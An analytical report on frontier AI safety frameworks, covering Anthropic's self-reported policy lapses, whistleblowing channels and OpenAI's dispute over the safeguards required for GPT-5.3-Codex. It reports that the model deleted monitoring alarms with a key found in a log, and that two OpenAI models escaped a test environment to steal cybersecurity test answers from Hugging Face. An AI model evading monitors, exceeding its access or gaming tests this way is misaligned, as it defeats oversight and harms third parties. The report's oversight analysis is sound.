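# Signs of box-ticking in adherence to frontier AI safety frameworks

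## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what would count as box-ticking?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer says how it will identify, test for and reduce catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The usual worries are that a model will help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, carry out large cyberattacks, or escape its developers' control. Most frameworks are based on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or stop.

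Developers write these frameworks themselves and mostly check their own compliance. As a result, a company might not do what it promised, or it might do everything it promised without seriously asking how dangerous its model is. The charge of box-ticking concerns the second possibility. It is hard to settle because a company can produce very similar paperwork whether or not it has thought hard about the danger.

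### Origins

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (then called ARC Evals), developed the idea in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer should state which capabilities its current protective measures can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought the worry premature, since both could agree to base the decision on test results. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and it was not sure that anyone could build tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

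Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said the policy's most notable feature was perhaps its commitment to pause scaling or delay releases whenever the company's safety procedures fell behind its models. Anthropic later dropped that commitment. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

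Then, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to adhere to these commitments and to be open about them, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

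*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least twelve companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

The twelve frameworks differ in what they contain. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve contain safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine contain capability thresholds, eight contain conditions for halting development, and seven express an intention to draw out a model's full ability during testing. METR counted only whether an element appears at all, which is a low standard.

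### From threat to safeguards

Anthropic has since replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but that version is a convenient example because it contains every link of the chain. One threat it covers is weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and which missing skill an AI model could supply. In this case, the concern is people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon but do not know how to get one.

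The developer then uses the threat to set a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For this threat, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help such people obtain, produce or deploy a weapon. To judge whether the help is significant, Anthropic compares what attackers could achieve with the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding, up to a year, and no specialised expertise at the start. OpenAI sets its corresponding threshold, called High, at meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021.

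Next, testing. Anthropic does not run the full battery on every model. It runs it when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through, which means either a fourfold rise in effective compute (a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. A named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, can also order the tests at discretion. The testers then have to do several things:

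- make a compelling case that they have mapped the most likely and consequential threats, and have not left out any that carries substantial risk;
- run tests that provide strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, and check that a poor score reflects the model rather than a badly designed test;
- try hard to elicit the ability, using versions of the model without its safety training and the resources a realistic attacker would have;
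- forecast, informally, how much better the model might do before the next round.

The results go into a Capability Report, which argues that the model is far enough below the threshold and makes a recommendation on deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to deploy the model. If they decide to deploy it, they first share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

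If the company cannot show that the model is safely below the threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it. It must then apply a higher set of safeguards, with defences against persistent attempts at misuse and security strong enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A Safeguards Report then goes to the same two executives. If the safeguards are not ready, the executives can approve interim measures that give the same assurance. Without such measures, the company must withdraw the model or, if the problem is security, delete its weights. It must also pause the training of any model of comparable ability until the security is in place.

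These steps rely on judgment, because no number defines a *compelling* case, *strong* evidence or *sufficiently* far below. Two teams could complete every step above and both end up with a Capability Report and two signatures, even if one had spent months trying to prove itself wrong and the other had spent a fortnight confirming what it already believed.

### The charge of box-ticking

Box-ticking is completing the steps a rule requires without answering the question about risk that the rule was written to settle. Judgment is a reasoned view, capable of changing a decision, of how large the risk is and what to do about it.

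The charge of box-ticking has an older history in engineering, where the best-known case is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all fourteen people aboard died. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had finished it the year before. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and so the work became "essentially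 a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) explained how that happened. The original manufacturers wrote the safety case over four years, for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed off or mitigated.

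The precedent bears fairly directly on AI, since several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks and Anthropic has acknowledged the method as an inspiration for its assessments. One of Haddon-Cave's criticisms also applies to Capability Reports. He said that safety cases tended to be written to show that a platform was safe instead of to examine why it might not be, which made them self-fulfilling. A Capability Report is also written to support a conclusion fixed in advance, that the threshold is still far off. Anthropic's requirements on elicitation and rival threat models are meant to counter this bias, and whether they succeed depends on how hard the testers try to challenge the conclusion.

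Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He wanted to keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", make them shorter, and have them written in-house with the people who run the equipment. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because complacency about the Nimrod grew out of three decades of flights, and no AI model has a record like that. The nearest equivalent would be that a developer's last model caused no disaster, which is a much weaker reason for confidence about a more capable one.

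### Box-ticking is not the same as breaking the rules

It helps to keep apart whether a company followed its steps and whether it judged the risk well. Each can occur without the other.

| | Risk judged well | Risk judged badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Steps followed** | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help with biological weapons, and added safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues report | Box-ticking: the Nimrod safety case, signed off with the fatal hazard unaddressed |
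| **Steps missed** | Hypothetical: a team lets a testing deadline slip in order to fix a flawed test, and holds the release until it has the result | Hypothetical: a developer releases a model without the weapons tests it promised, because staff assume the model is harmless |

The bottom row covers plain non-compliance. This is a real failing even in the bottom left, because nobody can check a company that departs from its own rules whenever it feels confident. The charge of box-ticking applies to the top right, and a search for missed steps will not detect it.

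None of these examples fits its row perfectly. The Nimrod safety case left 40% of its risks unresolved, so one could argue that it was never complete and belongs partly in the bottom row. It is in the top row because the people responsible went through the procedure and certified the result, but the distinction is not sharp. The evidence for the three developers' precautions comes largely from the developers themselves, and if a precaution later proved needless or too weak, the label "judged well" would be harder to defend.

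The hypothetical about the late test has some basis in fact. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval for one of its testing triggers from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic changed its rule rather than breaking it, but the case shows how a company could miss a step and still be using good judgment. The explanation is plausible, though a company that simply wanted to test less could give the same one.

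Whether a developer "judged well" also has to depend on how carefully it assessed the risk, whatever the outcome. The Nimrod's designers built in the danger decades before the fatal fire, and it was partly luck that no such fire happened sooner. A developer that releases a model after a careless assessment has judged the risk badly even if no harm follows, while a careful team can weigh the evidence it has and still be wrong.

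A firm that mechanically obeys a good rule is not box-ticking under the definition above. If a rule forbids release above a certain score, and the score tracks the danger, then obeying the rule answers the question about risk. Part of the attraction of an if-then commitment is that it removes judgment at the worst time to rely on it, when a finished model is waiting, competitors are close behind, and everyone involved would like to hear that the model is safe. But few current rules track the danger that well. Bengio and colleagues note that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking capabilities to it, and that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its real-world impact. Where the link between the test and the danger is loose, someone has to work out what the result means for risk.

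Researchers who study the frameworks draw a similar distinction. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has separate criteria for effectiveness, which is how far a framework would keep risk acceptable *if* the company followed it, and adherence, which is whether the company will follow it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, likewise separate compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company followed its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risk. A compliance review can distinguish the top row of the table from the bottom row, but distinguishing the left column from the right requires an adequacy review. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to a roughly annual outside review of "procedural compliance,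 not substantive outcomes", so even a perfect result would neither support nor rebut a charge of box-ticking.

Homewood and colleagues use the word "box-ticking" for a slightly different failure, in which some commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them, so reviewing them becomes an empty exercise. Each failure makes the other worse. If a company has promised only that it "may" consult outside experts, it can keep the promise without consulting anyone, and the reviewer can truthfully report that the company has complied.

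### When a sign is informative

A sign is evidence of box-ticking only if it is more likely at a company that is ticking boxes than at one that is exercising judgment. Many details that look suspicious are just as common at careful companies, so an outsider can't identify box-ticking just by collecting them.

Probability theory makes this exact. Write P(sign | box-ticking) for the probability of seeing the sign if the company is ticking boxes, and P(sign | judgment) for its probability if the company is exercising judgment. Then, by Bayes' rule:

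odds after = odds before × P(sign | box-ticking) ÷ P(sign | judgment)

Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a company is box-ticking rather than exercising judgment. (The numbers here are illustrative; nobody has measured them.) The company then publishes a clean adherence report, stating that it completed every step. If a box-ticking company and a conscientious one would each produce such a report with probability 0.9, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. The report may be entirely true, but it doesn't help the observer tell which kind of company this is.

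Now suppose a different sign has probability 0.6 under box-ticking and 0.3 under judgment. The ratio is 2, so finding the sign doubles the odds to 2 to 1 and raises the probability of box-ticking from one half to two thirds. This is useful evidence but far from proof, because three in ten conscientious companies would show the same sign. An observer who looks for the sign and doesn't find it has to count that too. Its absence has probability 0.4 under box-ticking and 0.7 under judgment, which lowers the odds from even to 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%.

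Evidence of judgment works the same way, with a ratio below 1. A delayed release is a plausible example, since a company that is only box-ticking has little reason to delay. But companies also delay products for many commercial reasons, and the more likely those are, the closer the ratio is to 1.

Haddon-Cave objected that safety cases were too long, sometimes for what he called the "thud factor". Length is a poor sign of box-ticking, because a team that has investigated a risk properly also has a lot to write down. He also objected that safety cases gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. That is a better sign, because people who had weighed the hazards would have ranked them.

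The same reasoning applies to having a framework at all. METR hoped in 2023 that adopting one would be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice danger and react to it. For that to hold, careful developers would have to adopt frameworks far more often than careless ones, which may have been the case when there was a single adopter. But once sixteen companies had promised frameworks at a summit and a state legislature had required them of large developers, careless companies also had reason to publish one, so having a framework became weaker evidence of care.

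The ratios for different signs can be multiplied only if the signs are independent. Two odd passages in one system card (the report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model) may not be, since the same team probably wrote both under the same time pressure. "Box-ticking" and "judgment" also describe particular decisions better than whole companies, because the same firm could think hard about biological weapons and treat security as a formality.

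The larger difficulty is that outsiders see a company's documents but rarely its deliberations. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the board and the Trust received the full Capability Report when the executives decided to deploy, while the public got a summary without the sensitive details. Anthropic did not commit to saying in that summary whether anyone had argued for holding the model back, or what test result would have changed the decision. Those facts are the most likely to differ between a company that ticks boxes and one that does not.

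An outside reviewer can get closer, depending on what the company allows. In the "minimalist" review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer looks at structural sources such as organisation charts and public documents, and would struggle to produce anything but the 0.9-and-0.9 kind of evidence. The "comprehensive" version adds internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems. Even then, they warn, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything, and a reviewer who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be generous. Haddon-Cave had the Ministry of Defence's help in tracing thirty years of the Nimrod's history, and he knew which hazard to look for because the aircraft had already caught fire.

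## What do the lapses that companies report about themselves show?

Outsiders see little of how a company reaches its decisions, so a company's own list of its lapses deserves a close reading. Anthropic published one on 15 October 2024, the day it replaced the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The list is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). After a year under the first version, the company had checked its adherence and found four instances where it "fell short of meeting the full letter of its requirements".

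Each entry is only a few sentences long, so a reader has to go back to the original rule and work out its purpose to judge whether the lapse mattered.

### The late tests and the swapped tasks

Anthropic's original policy (Anthropic, 2023) required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months. The three-month rule existed because a finished model can become more capable as people find better ways to prompt it, fine-tune it and connect it to tools. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said that staff had used the delay to improve their elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability), and that this made the tests better.

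Testing a model three days late adds little risk. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that a year of improvements made after training is equivalent to about tripling the training compute. At that rate, the improvements are equivalent to about 1% more compute after three days, 32% after three months and 73% after six months. Anthropic responded to the lapse by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, which allows far more untested improvement than the lapse did. The change could still be worthwhile if the less frequent tests are much more thorough.

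The swapped tasks belonged to a test of autonomy, a model's ability to gather resources and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic's original policy listed five tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One was to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks, which in practice meant three of the five.

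Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected them to change substantially. But it had promised to get the board's approval for any change to the policy, and to write the change into the policy before acting on it. It then replaced the tasks without updating the policy, and later conceded that one could read the policy as requiring an update.

Such a rule is meant to stop people who want a model to pass from switching to an easier test unnoticed. Anthropic believed that the new tasks were a stronger test of the same two-to-eight-hour standard. If so, it missed a required step but did not make the test easier. The self-review did not describe the new tasks, so readers cannot check this from the review.

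In October 2024, Anthropic then stopped specifying its tests in advance. Since that change, it has had to argue, from whatever evidence it has, that a model is far enough from the threshold. Its reason was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. That is a reasonable concern, but only five months earlier, in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that specifying worrying test results in advance helps "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the resulting thresholds are somewhat crude.

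### Why the other two matter more

The late tests still produced a result, and so did the swapped ones, if Anthropic is right about the new tasks. The remaining lapses are more serious because they affect what a result means.

Some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company named best-of-N (letting the model try many times and keeping its best attempt) and chain-of-thought prompting (getting it to reason step by step before it answers). The original policy called for tests with close to the best techniques the company had, because someone who stole the model would have every reason to use them. A low score from a test without such techniques isn't reassuring, because the model might have scored higher with them.

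A rough calculation with the five original autonomy tasks shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each task, and that the attempts are independent. With ten attempts, its chance of passing a given task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%. With one attempt per task, the chance of passing three is under 1%. The same model would look harmless in one test and probably set off the alarm in the other. (Anthropic did not say which of its tests were deficient, and its rule for the autonomy tasks already allowed ten tries, so this illustrates the mechanism and not what happened.)

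Anthropic said its internal Capability Report had disclosed the limitations, and it believed the risk that the tests had substantially understated the model's capabilities was low. It did not say whether it had rerun the tests with the missing techniques, which would have been the most direct way to check.

The problem was not new to the company. In May 2024 Anthropic reported that its Alignment Stress Testing team, an internal group that challenges the company's own safety work, had warned that the tests of Claude 3 Opus might not have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The board received the team's comments, and a US government agency received a summary. Setting up such a team and passing on its criticism is real evidence of judgment. It is unclear whether the deficient tests were the ones the team had already criticised, or whether Anthropic went on leaving out basic techniques after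 the warning.

Anthropic promised to track such gaps systematically. It also replaced some specific elicitation requirements with a general one, to match the effort it would expect from a realistic attacker. By version 2.2, Anthropic required at least basic fine-tuning, so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less often. That minimum does not mention best-of-N or chain-of-thought, although the wider requirement covers expert prompting.

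The other serious lapse concerned the safety buffer. Tests happen at intervals, so a model can become dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by designing its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, which would take about six times as much effective compute. Suppose a model narrowly passes a test at 1 unit of effective compute. The next test comes at 4 units, before the model becomes dangerous at 6. If the true gap is only threefold, the model can become dangerous at 3 units, before the next test.

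In a domain it did not name, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold gap. It said that nobody could yet predict such a gap with confidence, and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because, for the time being, capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Yet in May Anthropic had written that each new generation of models has "emergent capabilities", which make future models unusually hard to anticipate. These claims could both be true if progress in this domain happened to be smoother. Anthropic's reassurance depends on that, but it offered no evidence for it in the self-review.

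The buffer was also meant to protect against poor elicitation. Under the original policy, if Anthropic found it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop taking on new customers for that model and look for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw the model. So for a time the company had some tests that might have underestimated a model's capabilities, and at least one domain where it did not know how much error it could safely tolerate. It is not publicly known whether those tests were in that domain.

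The longer test interval used up some of the same margin. By Anthropic's informal estimate, a model that had grown almost fourfold since its last test and gained three months of later improvements would have about 5.3 times the effective compute it had at that test, which is within a sixfold buffer. With six months of improvements, the figure rises to about 6.9, which exceeds the buffer. The new policy avoided this conflict by having no fixed buffer.

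### Learning, or fitting the rules to the conduct?

Anthropic concluded that all four instances "posed minimal risk to the safety of our models". They also taught it that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. The table compares Anthropic's conduct with the rules that followed.

| What Anthropic had done | The rule from October 2024 | Still a lapse? |
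|---|---|---|
| Finished tests three days after a three-month interval | Full testing after six months of accumulated improvements | No |
| Changed the autonomy tasks without updating the policy | No fixed tasks; the company must argue that the model is far from the threshold | No |
| Left best-of-N or chain-of-thought out of some tests | Elicitation should match the effort of a realistic attacker | Probably |
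| Did not design one domain's tests around a sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how much test results may improve | No |

The right-hand column alone could support a hostile reading, because in three of the four cases the company broke a rule and then wrote a new one that its conduct would have satisfied.

The sympathetic reading is also quite strong. In its original policy, Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it", and it said from the start that the autonomy tasks would change. If nobody knew how to measure the sixfold buffer, keeping it would have put staff under pressure to produce a number anyway, and doing so would have been clear box-ticking.

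Anthropic complained that the calendar rule had put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This was candid and close to an admission of box-ticking, because the company was describing staff who met a deadline by doing less to find out how dangerous the model was. Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and put more people on the tests, but it did not explain why it lengthened the interval instead.

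The company's admissions are better evidence of its motives than the rewriting, which alone is little evidence because a conscientious company and a cynical one would both drop rules that had proved awkward. Anyone inside could have noticed a missed date, but an outsider had almost no way of discovering that some tests lacked best-of-N or that one domain had no proper buffer, so a company that cared only about appearances could have left those out.

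For the buffer, though, the motive matters less than the result, because an informal forecast does not provide a margin of safety. Anthropic said that quantitative predictions might become necessary, presumably once models are closer to being dangerous or improve less smoothly, but it had no replacement ready.

### How a lapse reaches the board, and sometimes the public

The four admissions came from Anthropic's review of itself. The company also has a standing channel for staff who think it has broken the policy. In 2023 it promised to set one up by the time it reached its next level of safeguards, and by May 2024 employees could already report concerns anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

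Anthropic did not publish the rules for this channel until December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish such rules, describes how the channel worked at the time. Staff reported through an outside software service, and the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. AIWI calls the policy partial because it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct came under separate policies that Anthropic had not published.

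The obvious weakness was that complaints went by default to the officer, who also approves deployments and so would often have made the decision in question. Anthropic has since fixed much of this. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives staff more than one choice of recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company must investigate every report promptly and document what it finds.

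The board also gets more information than it used to. Under version 2.2, the officer had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Under version 3.4, the board gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including those the company could not substantiate.

Anthropic's commitment to inform the public, by contrast, became weaker. In version 2.2 Anthropic said it would "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance", along with other difficulties in carrying out the policy. In version 3.4 it says only that it "may provide public notice" when a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

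Version 3.4 adds some public reporting. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports must discuss noteworthy cases where its risk mitigations departed from its earlier descriptions, and how this affected the level of risk. But all four lapses of 2024 concerned testing, not mitigation, and Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. So it could apparently withhold a similar list today without breaking its policy. Anthropic's log of policy updates contains no second list of this kind up to May 2026.

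Anthropic now also grades itself publicly against a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of dated safety goals. One goal was to build an internal method of breaking its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal had a date and a test set in advance, so it is harder to fudge than a general promise to improve. Still, Anthropic does the grading, and it says these goals are not hard commitments. It has to report a missed goal in a Risk Report, but missing one is not a breach.

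In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of its procedural compliance, and it kept that commitment in version 3.4. At the time of the promise, it expected to keep adjusting the list of commitments to check, because nobody had done such a review for this kind of policy before.

No such review appears to be public as of early December 2026, although at the promised pace at least one should have taken place. Anthropic may have commissioned one and kept it private, since neither version of the policy commits it to publishing the result. METR and the other outside evaluators in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) have the different job of assessing the risks and safeguards themselves.

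A procedural review would have worked best on the 2024 lapses that mattered least. It would have caught the late date and probably the change of tasks. A reviewer with a good checklist might also have noticed the missing techniques, but would not have had to work out whether their absence had hidden a dangerous ability. On the buffer, the reviewer could have reported that the company did not establish the sixfold gap, without asking how large the gap really was.

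### Why the company that discloses most can look worst

Anthropic's list is a poor basis for ranking it against other developers, because a published lapse has to get through several filters. The company must first have a rule precise enough to break. Then someone must notice the breach, and the company must decide to publish it. For a given set of rules:

published lapses = actual lapses × share noticed × share of those published

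The number of lapses a company publishes depends on how many it notices and chooses to disclose, as well as how many it commits. A hypothetical company that commits five lapses, notices four and publishes all four would look worse than one that commits twenty, notices five and publishes one. Judged by published lapses alone, the second company would seem four times as reliable, although it broke its rules four times as often. Vague rules distort the count further, since a company that promises to test "regularly" can hardly be late.

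Choosing what to disclose can also create the opposite bias, making a company's problems seem milder than they are, because harmless lapses are the easiest to disclose. Four admissions, all rated minimal risk by the company itself, could come from a careful developer or from a careless one that published only its smallest mistakes. The admission about missing elicitation counts somewhat against the second explanation, since it was not especially comfortable to make.

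Even the channels staff would use to report a lapse are hard to compare. As of December 2025, AIWI found that OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in 2024, after a series of scandals, while Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published theirs only in fragments or not at all. Outsiders therefore know less about how a breach at those companies would become known, though this does not show that any of them broke its framework more often than Anthropic did.

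Silence from a reporting channel is ambiguous as well. In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic told METR that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to the risk of its models sabotaging its work, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Perhaps there was nothing to report, or perhaps staff did not notice a problem or did not trust the channel. Distrust would not be irrational. AIWI cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US financial regulator, the SEC, involved people who had first reported internally. (Part of this simply reflects how common internal reporting is, since about three quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers had started that way.)

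A company can also fail to report a problem because it doesn't know about it. During the same review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

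AIWI suggests that companies regularly publish how many reports staff make through their internal reporting channels, how many are anonymous, and how often the people who make them suffer retaliation. These figures would leave companies less room to choose which lapses the public hears about. They would not reveal problems that nobody had noticed, and a high number of reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that a company has many breaches or that its staff feel safe reporting them.

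## Who decides what a framework required when its wording is disputed?

In its 2024 list, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done everything its rules required. Companies are less willing to agree when outsiders accuse them. In four disputes from 2025 and 2026, critics accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI of breaking their own frameworks. Each time, whether the company had done so depended on what a phrase meant or which models a rule covered.

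Several of the accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's case against OpenAI, Google and xAI. The article is useful for its detail, but it comes from one party to the disputes and mostly paraphrases the companies' replies.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for a High model

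OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three tests that the company uses as warning signs.

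The disputed rule is one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the harm a High model could do, and the next lists the safeguards OpenAI requires. When OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, these include safeguards against misalignment, which means a model working against its developer's intentions. OpenAI attached no other condition there. But in the column on harm, it wrote that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

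The Midas Project read the safeguards column as it stands. On that reading, OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High, and OpenAI did not appear to have them. OpenAI read the two columns together. It said in a note in the system card that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for High models that also have long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

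Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Gallagher notes that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

Yet the wording was ambiguous, and at least one reader had noticed ten months earlier. Zach Stein-Perlman's April 2025 review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but added "probably" and explained in a footnote that the text was confusing. Stein-Perlman had no wish to excuse OpenAI, and called it very untrustworthy on AI safety in the same review. So OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to justify a release, although it did not clarify the wording before a release depended on it.

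Other parts of the framework support each side. In a separate table, OpenAI lists a possible response to long-range autonomy, which is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any category. This supports OpenAI's claim that it had linked the safeguards to autonomy from the start. But it also counts against the company's reading, because if autonomy plus a High rating already leads to a misalignment report in every category, the separate requirement for cybersecurity adds very little.

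An appendix narrows the dispute. It lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by establishing one or more of several claims, including that the model lacks autonomous capability. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. It would have had to support that claim with tests of autonomy and include it in a Safeguards Report for its internal Safety Advisory Group. On OpenAI's own reading, it could go ahead as long as it had no evidence of autonomy.

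The practical difference is the burden of proof. This matters a lot here because OpenAI said it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

OpenAI therefore treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had dangerous cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model fell short on autonomy, which it also could not measure well.

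The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In one exercise, the model set off so many alarms that it was blocked from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that held the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. US government testers saw the model keep making progress over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it rarely deceived covertly.

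OpenAI also monitored its staff's use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring was done only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI could rely only on the claim about autonomy.

A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the lack of autonomy. California's attorney general, who enforces the state's law on frameworks, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No outside authority appears to have ruled on the question.

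Five months later, the narrower reading was less help to OpenAI. In July 2026 two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), the models reportedly operated independently for days. If so, they would seem to meet the condition that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked "where are the safeguards now".

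The incident shows how soon OpenAI needed the autonomy test it lacked in February. It does not prove the company wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was an older model.

It also started another argument over wording. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that reached its highest level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston accepted that the flaws in the Hugging Face attack might not have been severe enough to meet this criterion. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, and OpenAI's wording for this second criterion does not mention severity. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

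On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI still had not publicly settled whether the February release had complied with the existing version.

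### Anthropic and the meaning of "publicly deploy"
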